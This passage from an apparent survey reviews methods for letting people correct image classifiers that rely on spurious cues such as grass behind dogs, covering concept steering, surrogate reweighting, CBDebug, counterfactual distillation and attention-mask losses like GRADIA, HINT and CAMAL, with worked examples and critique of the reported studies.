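Labarta and colleagues note that the 100% success rate is a ceiling effect, meaning that the tasks were too easy to distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one. A person could see the causes of both faults in the picture, and one participant asked for a case they "genuinely could not figure out" alone. The gender task also always came second, so practice may explain why it took fewer attempts.

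One participant corrected the text problem on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or identifying the responsible component. Two others each corrected a prediction without identifying the component. This is possible because the screen shows the correct label. One of them strengthened components for bananas and cities until the model gave the correct answers, "banana" and "Berlin". But strengthening "banana" in a picture known to show a banana doesn't reveal why the model was wrong, and the same setting could make the model label a lemon as a banana.

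Seven of the eight participants did the opposite and switched off components they suspected. This is a better test of a spurious concept because it shows whether the wrong answer depends on that concept. Labarta and colleagues think the display encouraged this because it ranked components by their contribution to the prediction.

Steering corrects one picture at a time. Of the eight participants, three warned that a correction to one prediction might not carry over to other pictures, and three worried that changing one component would affect others. One suggested showing a score for the effect on the whole model next to the local result. However, only one participant correctly understood what the slider did. Four thought it changed the model's weights, and one thought it fine-tuned the model. Someone who believed this could close the tool thinking the fault was repaired, although the model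 would be unchanged for the next picture.

### Turning a concept up or down in a surrogate model

A more lasting correction is to change the weight a concept has in every prediction. *InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) lets users do this without writing code. Two of the researchers had previously worked on ConceptExplainer, which could display the influence of concepts but not change it.

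InterVLS uses a *surrogate*, a simple model trained to imitate the classifier under study. The software cuts each picture into segments and compares them with 584 named concepts, such as "grass" or "bookcase". A concept's score for a picture is its best match among the segments. For each class, the surrogate computes a weighted sum of these scores. Training adjusts the weights to reproduce the classifier's answers, and a penalty on large weights keeps most of them near zero.

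The user sees the concepts with the largest weights for a class and can "like" or "dislike" each one. The surrogate then trains again with the constraint that a liked concept must have at least 1.1 times its original weight and a disliked one at most 0.9 times. In one example, trousers have a weight of 1.2 for the class "person", so disliking them would limit the weight to 1.08. A user who wants a larger change has to repeat the process.

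Huang and colleagues demonstrate the tool with a hypothetical engineer who examines a classifier for the 20 classes of Pascal VOC. For dogs, the surrogate has an average precision of 90.72%, compared with 99.94% for the classifier. Average precision measures how consistently a model ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. The engineer raises the influence of "dog", which adds about two points. He then raises "dog" and "fur" and lowers "grass", "terraces" and "apron", which adds another 0.48. After eight rounds, the surrogate reaches 94%. The demonstration doesn't show how much lowering "grass" contributed, because he changed several concepts together.

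A more basic limitation is that these changes affect only the surrogate, so the original classifier keeps any reliance on grass. To benefit from the correction, an engineer would have to replace the classifier with the surrogate, which would mean a drop of about six points for dogs. For sheep, however, the surrogate scored higher than the classifier even before tuning, at 96.25% against 95.31%, and the hypothetical engineer's tuning brought it past the classifier for television monitors and bicycles.

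The retraining may also counteract the user's changes. Huang and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate with settings similar to those of the original training, in which it learns from the classifier's predictions. If the classifier relies on grass, training the surrogate to imitate it will tend to push the weight of grass up to the permitted maximum, and may also raise the weights of related concepts the user hasn't limited, such as trees.

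Ten computer science graduate students tried the tool, and all made the surrogate outperform the classifier on bicycles and television monitors. They took an average of seven minutes for the first class and four for the second. This shows that the controls are easy to use, but not that people removed spurious concepts. The tool previews how changing each weight would affect performance, so a user can improve the score by following the preview.

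Strengthening a spurious correlation can even improve the score. In the television monitor example, the engineer raises the weight of "television stand". Stands often appear with televisions in this dataset, so the change improves the score there, but a stand doesn't define a television. A surrogate tuned this way may be more likely to classify an image of an empty stand as a television.

### Deleting concepts and retraining

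The first part of a *concept bottleneck model* scores the concepts in a picture, and the second part predicts the class from those scores alone. A user can therefore delete a concept from the classifier by setting that concept's weight to zero.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* explains why deleting a concept is often not enough. Suppose a model adds 2 points for grass, 0.5 for trees and 0.5 for a dog's muzzle, and answers "dog" if the total is above 1.5 and "cat" otherwise. A dog on a lawn with trees behind it scores 3 and a cat in the same place scores 2.5, so the model calls both dogs. Deleting grass lowers the scores to 1 and 0.5, and the model now calls both cats, because it had relied so heavily on grass that it learned too little about muzzles.

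Retraining can help the model learn about muzzles, but the training pictures still show most dogs outdoors. The easiest way to recover the lost accuracy may be to raise the weight of trees, which restores the same shortcut through a different concept. Even without retraining, deletion can leave some of the shortcut in place because the remaining concepts may partly represent the deleted one.

CBDebug, the method proposed in the same work, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. The user only has to mark concepts as spurious. The software then records how strongly each training image shows these concepts and looks for combinations of concept and class that occur more often than expected by chance.

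To do this, it makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks the link between grass and dogs. It trains a small classifier to estimate *η*, the probability that a given combination comes from the shuffled copy, and gives each picture the weight

$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

In the running example, 900 of the 2,000 pictures, or 45%, show dogs on grass. Half of the pictures show grass and half show dogs, so shuffling reduces this share to 25%. Each picture of a dog on grass therefore gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Cats on grass make up 5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each of these pictures gets a weight of 5. The two groups, 900 dogs on grass and 100 cats on grass, then have a total weight of 500 each, so grass no longer helps predict the class.

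Large weights on a few pictures can make training unstable. CBDebug therefore also alters pictures with low weights, which fit the spurious pattern. It pastes in patches of the unwanted concepts or blends in an image of one, without changing the label. A picture of a waterbird on water might have bamboo added, while one of a waterbird on land stays unchanged.

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts in two kinds of model. PIP-Net represents concepts by image patches, and Post-hoc CBM by words. The table shows the average worst-group accuracy on the artificial birds of Waterbirds and the cats and dogs of MetaShift:

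| Model and dataset | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deletion helped PIP-Net a little but made Post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because PIP-Net can use 100 to 200 concepts, compared with 10 to 30 for Post-hoc CBM. Ordinary retraining repaired most of the damage in Post-hoc CBM but also brought back background concepts. One bird model originally relied on "beach", "sea" and "forest", among other concepts. After deletion and ordinary retraining, "water" and "bamboo" were among its most important concepts. After CBDebug, its top five concepts for each class all described parts of birds.

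This is stronger evidence than ESCAPE's because it measures the groups that the shortcut harms, and because the comparison with ordinary retraining shows that more training alone isn't enough. The results still varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions for Post-hoc CBM on birds. In that setting, using the new weights without altering any pictures gave a slightly higher average (55.6%) than the full method, which did better in the other three settings.

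Some of the variation may come from the users. Two people marked the concepts of each trained model. For PIP-Net, their average agreement was 97.9% on birds and 82.4% on cats and dogs. For Post-hoc CBM, it was only 51.4% and 44.8%. Post-hoc CBM's words may be harder to judge than PIP-Net's image patches because a word doesn't show what the model responds to. The concept list included "greenness", which could refer to leaves or feathers.

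The marks also apply to every class at once. A user might want to stop grass from counting towards "dog" but keep it for a class such as "meadow", and CBDebug doesn't allow this. Its weights also can't help if the training data contains no exceptions, such as cats on grass, to give more weight to. The software would then have to rely on its altered pictures.

### Adding pictures that break the link

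A user can also add the missing exceptions to the data, as the researchers did with female doctors and male nurses in the first section's example. Real photographs of rare combinations can be hard to find, so some tools generate images instead.

Kwon, Lee and colleagues took this approach in 2022 with DASH, a visual tool for correcting image classifiers with synthetic data. As Ahn and colleagues describe it, users identify biases from irrelevant concepts by observation, and a generative adversarial network (GAN) produces random images to reduce those biases. For the cat and dog classifier, useful images would include cats on lawns and dogs on sofas. The method depends on the quality of the generator because if the generated cats share a visible flaw, for example, the classifier could learn the flaw as a new shortcut.

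*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) presents counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses the classifier to determine which images to make. It alters a training image as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher", who can be a person, then decides whether the alteration affected the feature that defines the class.

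Suppose the software edits a photo of a dog on grass to try to make the classifier predict "cat". If replacing the lawn with a carpet changes the prediction to "cat", the person sees that the animal is still a dog, and the software adds the new picture to the training data with the label "dog". This adds an example to one of the rare groups, dogs indoors, and nobody has to name grass or suspect it beforehand. If the software had instead turned the dog into a convincing cat, the new prediction would be correct, and the person would discard the picture. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can start again.

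The researchers compared four teachers on a simple dataset, in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is a spurious clue:

| Teacher | How it decides | Effect after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Uses a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation | Largest improvement |
| Human | Looks at the original and altered pictures | Improvement |
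| Mask | Checks whether the changes fall in the region that defines the class | Improvement |
| Random | Keeps or discards each picture with equal probability | Accuracy fell to chance |

The results with the random teacher show that extra pictures aren't enough without good judgements. They also show how a careless person can make the method fail. If the software has turned a dog into a cat and the person keeps the picture by mistake, a picture of a cat enters the training data labelled "dog". A few such errors may do little harm, but random decisions ruined the classifier.

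Most of the other experiments used the oracle. The next table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and spurious feature, each counted equally. The middle column is for synthetic pictures made with the same type of generator but without regard to the classifier's weaknesses:

| Task | Original | Undirected synthetic pictures | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
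| Smiling, with a copyright tag as the clue | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, with gender as the clue | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples, with the hospital as the clue | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle, with size as the clue | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

Undirected pictures didn't help in three of the five tasks, so the gains from CFKD come mainly from choosing pictures that expose the classifier's mistakes. One existing correction method did slightly better on the tissue samples. These results don't cover DASH, in which a person guides the process.

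The follicle task is the most realistic. Biologists distinguish "primordial" from "growing" follicles in rat ovaries by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and a rule based only on size would classify 82% of the dataset's 1,507 pictures correctly. Redrawing a heatmap wouldn't correct a model that relied on size, just as it wouldn't help with the black cat mistaken for a dog because of its colour. CFKD reveals the problem because the altered picture changes the follicle's size but not its cell layers.

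The method also still worked when the spurious correlation was perfect, so the rare groups were empty. It can create the missing pictures, whereas reweighting the data requires at least a few real ones. This would help in cases like the hospital tag that appeared on every X-ray of one class.

The method's success depends heavily on the software that alters the pictures. Accuracy on the tissue samples rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with the best of four programs, but stayed the same or fell with the other three. A weak program may make changes a person can't see, or always change the same thing.

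There is much less evidence for CFKD with human teachers than for CFKD as a whole. People took part only in the experiment with squares, where the spurious correlation was weaker than in the main comparison and anyone could see what had changed. The oracle learned from data without the artificial correlation, but an engineer with such data could train the classifier on it directly. For follicles, a human teacher would need to know how to count cell layers. The researchers also acknowledge that human feedback becomes impractical for thousands of images.

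## Correcting attention with drawn masks

A person can also draw on the picture to correct a classifier that relies on the lawn. The person checks the attention map and, if it doesn't cover the right things, draws a *mask* over the region that should matter. The software then fine-tunes the classifier on both the class labels and the masks. The *attention loss* is the part of the training objective that penalises differences between the attention map and the mask.

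### Editing a map that feeds the prediction

In most classifiers, the heatmap plays no part in the prediction. In *Attention Branch Network*, Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018) proposed a network that uses the map to make its prediction. One branch produces an attention map, which weights the picture's features, and a second branch predicts the class from the weighted features. Changing the map can therefore change the prediction immediately.

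*Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (Mitsuhara, Fukui et al., 2019) used this property to let people correct the network. In one example, a photograph labeled "Dalmatian" showed a Dalmatian and a soccer ball. The map highlighted the ball, and the network classified the image as "soccer ball". When someone erased the highlight on the ball and painted one on the dog, the prediction changed to "Dalmatian".

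The researchers edited the attention maps of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had misclassified, which corrected 168 of the answers. The editors knew the right class, and the edits could not lower accuracy because every answer was already wrong. The other 832 answers stayed wrong even with a corrected map, which suggests that a misplaced map was rarely the only problem.

Editing a map corrects one picture, like the activation steering in the previous section. To make the correction last, Mitsuhara and colleagues fine-tuned both branches with the loss

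$$L=L_{att}+L_{per}+\gamma\,\|M'-M\|_2$$

The first two terms are the ordinary prediction losses of the two branches. *M* is the network's map, *M′* is the edited map, and *γ* weights the difference between them. The earlier layers, which extract the features, stayed fixed.

For ImageNet, 43 people edited 30,917 attention maps of misclassified training pictures, about 720 each. They dragged the mouse to add or remove attention while the tool displayed the network's three most likely answers. On ten randomly chosen classes, the smallest network's error rate fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. On the 100 hardest classes, a larger network's error rate fell only from 31.16% to 30.88%. The gains were larger on a small set of bird photographs when the network had no earlier training on ImageNet. The smallest network's accuracy there rose from 32.4% to 37.0%. The researchers built the bird maps from circles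 that people had drawn in an earlier study, rather than editing them by hand.

These comparisons are with the Attention Branch Network before fine-tuning. The results don't include a network that received the same extra training without the edited maps, so some of the improvement may come from the training itself. The method also requires a model with an attention branch, so an engineer with an ordinary classifier would have to add the branch and train it before anyone could edit a map.

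### Ranking regions by their effect on the answer

Even when a network uses its attention map, the later layers can ignore what the map highlights. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues found this problem in models that answer questions about pictures (*Taking a HINT*). Such a model may say that bananas are yellow whatever the picture shows, because "yellow" is the usual answer in the training data.

HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) therefore compares people's attention with the gradients of the correct answer's score. The model receives a picture as a set of regions that an object detector has proposed. For each region, the software calculates a human importance from the average human attention inside and outside it, and a network importance *g* by adding up the gradients of the score with respect to the region's features. The loss counts only pairs of regions that the network ranks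 in the wrong order:

$$L_{HINT}=\sum_{(r',r)\in S}|g_{r'}-g_r|+\lambda L_{task}$$

Here *S* is the set of misordered pairs, and *L_task* is the ordinary loss for answering correctly. Suppose people find the dog more important than the grass, but the network gives the dog an importance of 0.3 and the grass 0.5. This pair adds 0.2 to the loss. If the two values were swapped, the pair would add nothing, because HINT corrects how the regions are ranked and doesn't require the model to ignore any of them.

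The human maps came from an experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. They covered about 6% of the data. The researchers tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test, so that memorised answers fail:

| Model | All questions | Yes/no | Numbers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.5% | 45.2% | 12.0% | 43.0% |
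| Human maps applied to the attention weights | 39.4% | 43.0% | 11.9% | 45.0% |
| HINT | 46.7% | 67.3% | 10.6% | 45.9% |

Training the attention weights to match people's attention didn't help overall. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that these weights depend only on the earlier part of the network, while the gradients depend on all of it. They also covered regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

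HINT's gain came mostly from yes/no questions, and its score on number questions fell. Its agreement with people's attention on new pictures also stayed low, as the rank correlation rose only from 0.007 to 0.06. It is hard to attribute a seven-point gain to such a small change in which parts of a picture the model uses. A control trained with human maps from the wrong pictures would show whether the maps' content mattered.

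HINT needs no attention branch, but it adjusts a gradient, so the software must be able to compute gradients of gradients. The published version also needs a model that works on proposed regions. Most image classifiers don't work this way, so a tool for them has to compare whole maps.

### The reasonability matrix

GRADIA, the method of Gao and colleagues, applies the attention loss to a Grad-CAM map, so it works on an ordinary convolutional network without changing its structure. It also has people correct a different set of pictures from Mitsuhara and colleagues, who collected only misclassified ones and so left out every dog that the classifier labelled correctly by relying on the grass.

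To include these, Gao and colleagues sort pictures by two criteria, whether the answer is correct and whether the attention map is reasonable. The result is the *reasonability matrix*, shown here with examples from the cat and dog classifier:

| | Reasonable map | Unreasonable map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A dog, with its muzzle highlighted | A dog, with the lawn highlighted |
| Wrong answer | A cat called a dog, with the cat highlighted | A cat called a dog, with the lawn highlighted |

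Annotators ask whether the highlighted area contains the details a person would need to classify the picture, and whether it contains unnecessary details unrelated to the class. A map is reasonable only if the first answer is yes and the second is no. A map that covers both the dog and the lawn is unreasonable because the lawn is an unnecessary detail.

The annotator then draws a mask for every picture with a wrong answer or an unreasonable map.

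### The objective and the attention loss

GRADIA fine-tunes the model on its original training pictures and on the pictures with masks. The three groups that need correction each have their own balance between prediction and attention:

$$\begin{aligned}L={}&L_{train}+\alpha L^{(p)}_{UA}+(1-\alpha)L^{(a)}_{UA}\\&+\beta L^{(p)}_{UIA}+(1-\beta)L^{(a)}_{UIA}\\&+\gamma L^{(p)}_{RIA}+(1-\gamma)L^{(a)}_{RIA}\end{aligned}$$

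The superscript *p* stands for the prediction loss and *a* for the attention loss. UA means an unreasonable map with an accurate answer, UIA an unreasonable map with an inaccurate answer, and RIA a reasonable map with an inaccurate answer. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* lie between 0 and 1. For pictures that the model classifies correctly for the wrong reason, Gao and colleagues suggest an *α* below 0.5, so that the attention loss has more weight than the prediction loss.

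The attention loss is the average absolute difference between the map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the mask. The two-by-two map in the first section had the values 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, with the dog in the first cell and the grass in the last. A person who marks only the dog draws the mask 1, 0, 0, 0. The loss is

$$L^{(a)}=\frac{|1-1|+|0-0|+|0-0|+|0.5-0|}{4}=0.125$$

If the model classifies this dog correctly with a prediction loss of 0.20, and *α* is 0.3, the picture contributes

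$$0.3\times0.20+0.7\times0.125=0.1475$$

Training can lower this number by raising the model's confidence in "dog" or by reducing the map's values over the grass. If training used only the prediction loss, it would not push the model to change its map as long as its answers were right.

Gao and colleagues also considered the squared difference but found the absolute difference more robust to imprecise drawing. Suppose a user outlining a dog accidentally includes one cell of background, where the map has the value 0.1 and the drawn mask has 1. Three cells of grass each have the value 0.3 in the map and 0 in the mask. With absolute differences, the drawing mistake and the attention to grass each add 0.9 to the total. With squared differences, the mistake adds 0.81 and the grass only 0.27, so training would do more to match the mistake than to remove attention from the grass.

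### Study 1: which pictures to correct

Gao and colleagues tested the method on the task of telling men from women in photographs. They used 5,000 pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, split evenly between the two classes. They trained a ResNet50 network on 3,500 pictures, used 750 for the corrections and kept 750 for testing.

Among the 750 pictures for correction, the annotator found 232 with unreasonable attention maps, and the model misclassified 119. Fifty-six pictures had both faults, so 295 had at least one. The model classified the other 176 pictures with unreasonable maps correctly, so a search through its errors would have missed them.

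The researchers fine-tuned four versions of the model and recruited people to judge the maps on the test pictures. Three people answered the two questions, and the researchers used the majority answer. Seven others rated each map from 1 to 5. IoU (intersection over union) is the area that a map and a person's mask share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

| Pictures with masks | Masks | Accuracy | Reasonable maps | IoU | Rating |
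|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.13% | 45.2% | 0.23 | 2.82 |
| Wrong answers | 119 | 82.53% | 72.4% | 0.32 | 3.68 |
| Unreasonable maps | 232 | 81.86% | 79.5% | 0.34 | 3.81 |
| Either fault | 295 | 82.93% | 81.6% | 0.36 | 3.97 |

With all 295 masks, the share of reasonable maps rose by 36 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points, or six of the 750 test pictures, which is not a significant difference.

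The researchers credit the reasonability matrix for the better maps, but the version trained on unreasonable maps also had almost twice as many masks as the version trained on wrong answers, which could explain its better result. A fairer test would compare 119 masks from each group and 119 from randomly chosen pictures. The first 119 masks, which don't require the matrix, already brought 27 of the 36 points.

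The full matrices for the test pictures show where the improvement went:

| Test pictures | No masks | 295 masks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasonable map | 306 | 518 |
| Correct, unreasonable map | 310 | 104 |
| Wrong, reasonable map | 33 | 94 |
| Wrong, unreasonable map | 101 | 34 |

Without masks, the model was right on 90% of the pictures with reasonable maps and 75% of those with unreasonable ones. If correcting a map raised accuracy by the same 15 points, the 273 additional reasonable maps would have added about 40 correct answers instead of six. Many misclassified pictures gained a reasonable map but were still misclassified. A picture that is hard to classify, for example because the person is small or turned away, may produce both a poor map and a wrong answer, and correcting the map doesn't make the picture easier.

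Gao and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuning with masks tended to shrink the highlighted area. In some maps, this removed skateboards and animals. In others, the area had already been in the right place and became so small that they could no longer recognise anything in it. They suspect that this caused some of the wrong answers that came with reasonable maps, and they suggest adding a penalty for maps that leave out the main object.

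Assessing maps also took longer than the researchers expected. Each participant assessed 3,000 maps, four for each test picture, which took five days on average. An engineer who used the method would need to assess only one map per picture, but would also have to draw the masks.

### Study 2: GRADIA and the Attention Branch Network

The second study used the same photographs to compare GRADIA with the method of Mitsuhara and colleagues. More of the Attention Branch Network's pictures needed correction, so it received 433 masks. The study reused the GRADIA model from the first study, which had received 295 masks, and new participants judged it.

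| Model | Masks | Accuracy | Reasonable maps | IoU | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Branch Network | 0 | 81.20% | 22.9% | 0.19 | 2.96 |
| The same, with masks | 433 | 82.40% | 5.9% | 0.29 | 2.81 |
| GRADIA | 295 | 82.93% | 81.6% | 0.36 | 3.89 |

The differences in accuracy were again not significant. The masks raised the Attention Branch Network's IoU, but people found its maps less reasonable than before because more of them contained irrelevant objects (706 of 750, up from 576). People judged that 739 of the maps made after training with masks had enough detail to classify the person. Only 112 of GRADIA's maps contained irrelevant objects, but fewer of them, 670, had enough detail.

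A tool that reports only IoU could show progress while the attention maps cover more background. Suppose a person marks 40 cells of an image. A map that covers 10 of these cells and 10 others has an IoU of 10/50, or 0.2. If it grows to cover 30 of the marked cells and 40 others, its IoU rises to 30/80, or 0.375. The second map covers four times as much background, so an annotator would have more reason to reject it.

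This comparison used only a few hundred masks, which puts the Attention Branch Network at a disadvantage because its extra branch adds parameters to train. Mitsuhara and colleagues had used tens of thousands of edited maps for ImageNet. The result mainly shows that GRADIA is the better choice for someone who can draw only a few hundred masks.

In the last part of the study, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller pretrained network, ResNet18, on very few pictures, all of which had masks. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random picture of one class than to a random picture of the other. Averaged over ten random selections, GRADIA improved on training without masks in every case:

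| Pictures per class | Improvement in AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1.9% |

The masks also helped the Attention Branch Network, but less. With so few pictures, labels alone leave many explanations for the difference between the classes, and a mask rules out most of them. If the only two training pictures show a man with a bicycle and a woman in a kitchen, the labels aren't enough to tell whether the task is about people or places.

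The improvement did not depend much on the balance between the two losses, as long as the attention loss had some weight. However, drawing a mask takes longer than choosing a label. The study didn't test whether spending the same time labelling more pictures would have helped as much. The falling gains in the table suggest that it might when new pictures are easy to get.

### Losses for imperfect masks

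Later methods deal more directly with the mistakes people make when they draw. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) adopted RES, which assumes that a mask may have an inexact boundary, leave out relevant parts, and, unlike a heatmap, mark each cell only as in or out. The paper cites tests in which RES did better than GRADIA and HAICS, an earlier method that trains on scribbles. According to *DUE* (2024), the MAGI method handles several noisy and incomplete annotations.

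Even a perfect mask creates a problem for GRADIA's loss. The mask has the value 1 over the whole dog, so the loss reaches zero only if the map is equally strong from nose to tail, although the muzzle may be enough to recognise a dog. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared this loss with three others, including a new one called the Energy loss. It is the share of the map's total that falls inside the mask, with a minus sign so that training increases the share:

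$$L_{Energy}=-\frac{\sum_{i}M_iA_i}{\sum_{i}A_i}$$

*Mᵢ* is the value of the mask at position *i*, and *Aᵢ* is the value of the map at that position, with negative values removed. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the average of the map outside the mask minus its average inside.

Two small cases show how the losses differ. In the first, the mask is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the map is 1, 0, 0, 0.5, because the model also uses the grass. In the second, the dog fills two cells, so the mask is 1, 1, 0, 0. The map is 1, 0.2, 0, 0, because the model mostly uses the head.

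| Loss | Grass also highlighted | Mostly the head highlighted | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference (GRADIA) | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy inside the mask (HAICS) | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Squared values outside the mask (RRR*) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | −0.67 | −1 | −1 |
| CAMAL | −0.83 | −0.60 | −1 |

The cross-entropy loss gives the first map a perfect value, so it would not reduce the attention on the grass. GRADIA's loss and CAMAL penalise the second map more than the first, although there is nothing wrong with relying on a dog's head. RRR* and the Energy loss do not penalise the second map, because they penalise only attention on the grass. However, RRR* does not directly reward attention on the dog, so a map of zeros would incur no penalty.

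The difference matters most when people draw boxes instead of outlines, because a box around a dog also contains some lawn. A loss that requires an even map would train the model to highlight the lawn in the corners. Rao and colleagues found that the Energy loss kept the focus on the object even with boxes, which are much quicker to draw. They report that boxes on as few as 1% of the training pictures gave useful guidance. A small number of boxes also improved accuracy on a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture had the matching background, so the model had no exceptions to learn from.

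### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hundal and colleagues tested CAMAL with six networks, including transformers, on breast ultrasound scans and photographs of pets and flowers. They used the masks that came with the datasets. CAMAL gave higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points on the ultrasound scans, but the accuracy of MaxViT, the most accurate network, changed by less than one point on every dataset.

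They also trained models with rough regions guessed by CLIP, which matches pictures to text, in place of the masks. For one transformer on the pet photographs, CAMAL gave an IoU with the true outlines of 73.2% and an accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 5.1% and 91.5% for the guessed regions. CAMAL was more accurate in only half of the 18 combinations. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit is better maps. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, so a model that relied on a shortcut could still have scored well. The experiment may therefore understate the value of accurate masks when backgrounds change.

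CAMAL also needs less computation. Grad-CAM normally needs a separate backward pass through the network for every picture. Hundal and colleagues add up the class scores of a whole batch and do one backward pass, which gives the same maps. Gao and colleagues regretted that users of their method couldn't see the effect of a correction straight away, and faster training would shorten that wait.

A single map can also mislead because a classifier chooses between classes. If a lawn adds 5 points to both the "dog" and "cat" scores, it appears on the "dog" map but doesn't affect the choice between them. *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) therefore uses the maps of both classes when training on two-class tasks. One of its losses compares the human map with the difference between the two class maps. Another also trains the wrong class's map to match the inverse of the human map,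 and a third trains it to match the inverse of the right class's map.

| AUC | Correct class only | Difference | Inverse of human map | Inverse of model's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| Fake irises | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| Synthetic faces | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |

Two of the new losses clearly helped with synthetic faces, where most of the test pictures came from image generators that weren't in the training set. All three did slightly worse on X-rays. The iris results varied by about 0.09 between training runs, so the gain of 0.004 means little. Piland and colleagues also trained models to highlight the edges of the picture, which earlier work had shown is possible without harming accuracy. An attention loss can evidently change a map without changing the answers, so it takes a separate test to find out whether the loss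 changes what the model relies on.

The effect may not carry over from one kind of map to another either. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) trained four networks to match a map of their average activations to masks of manufacturing defects. That map improved for three of the networks, but the Grad-CAM map improved significantly only for ResNet50. For ConvNeXt-T, the Grad-CAM result was identical with and without the masks.

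Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, replaced drawn masks with records of where people looked in a picture. He adjusted only the attention weights of a vision transformer, and its attention maps moved closer to human gaze with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. When he applied an equivalent procedure to ResNet50 with Grad-CAM maps, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the maps' correlation with human gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Gao and colleagues saw no such damage with the same type of network, but they trained on masks drawn for the task. People who look freely at a picture tend to notice animals and small objects first, whether or not these define the class.

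## Correcting attention with clicks and yes-or-no answers

GRADIA's best result required 295 drawn masks, and someone first had to assess 750 heatmaps to find the pictures that needed one. With other tools, people do less work on each picture, such as clicking or answering "yes" instead of drawing an outline, or they work on fewer pictures.

### One region for every face

*Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaced the drawing with a single choice. Its main example was a network that detects lipstick in CelebA's celebrity photographs. People who wear lipstick in these photographs usually wear other make-up too, and the network's heatmaps highlighted the eyes and eyebrows as well as the mouth. The user looks at a few of these heatmaps and picks the mouth from ten rectangles on a diagram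 of a face. Software that detects facial landmarks then finds the mouth in each photograph, so one choice can cover the whole collection of more than 200,000.

The attention loss compares *G*, the cells where the heatmap exceeds 0.5, with *S*, the chosen region:

$$L=-\ln\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|}$$

If the highlighted area has 20 cells and includes all 10 cells of the mouth, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, while a perfect match gives a loss of zero.

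Yang and colleagues tested three attributes, each with another attribute that usually accompanies it. The table gives the accuracy before and after fine-tuning on pictures that show the first attribute:

| Attribute (usual companion) | With the companion | Without the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick (heavy make-up) | 98.1% → 98.3% | 82.2% → 83.3% |
| High cheekbones (smile) | 70.2% → 71.4% | 47.4% → 61.3% |
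| Double chin (chubby) | 90.9% → 94.3% | 81.8% → 86.5% |

The gains are larger without the companion, as expected if the network relies on it less. But a network that answered "lipstick" more often would also improve in both columns, because everyone in these pictures wears lipstick. The comparison leaves out people with heavy make-up and no lipstick, the group that would best distinguish between these explanations.

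Yang and colleagues also tried changing the training data. A network trained only on pictures of mouths reached 56.9% on the ordinary test set. A network trained on those pictures plus the normal training set reached 93.1%, about the same as with the attention loss (93.3%), but its heatmaps still covered the eyes.

The method works because every face has the same layout. No template would find the dog in every photograph of a lawn, so the user has to mark those pictures one by one.

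### Left and right clicks

He and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, built a click-based system that shows a picture with its heatmap. The user left-clicks the centre of anything the network should use and right-clicks anything it should ignore. The middle button clears the picture. Users can leave regions unmarked or skip a picture entirely.

A left click gives a point, so the loss can't compare the map with an outline. Instead, it measures the distance from the map's centre of mass to the click. For right clicks, the software divides the map into segments and adds up the values in the segments that the user clicked:

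$$L_{pos}=\left\|\frac{\sum_i A_i\mathbf{r}_i}{\sum_i A_i}-\mathbf{p}\right\|,\qquad L_{neg}=\sum_{i\in N}A_i$$

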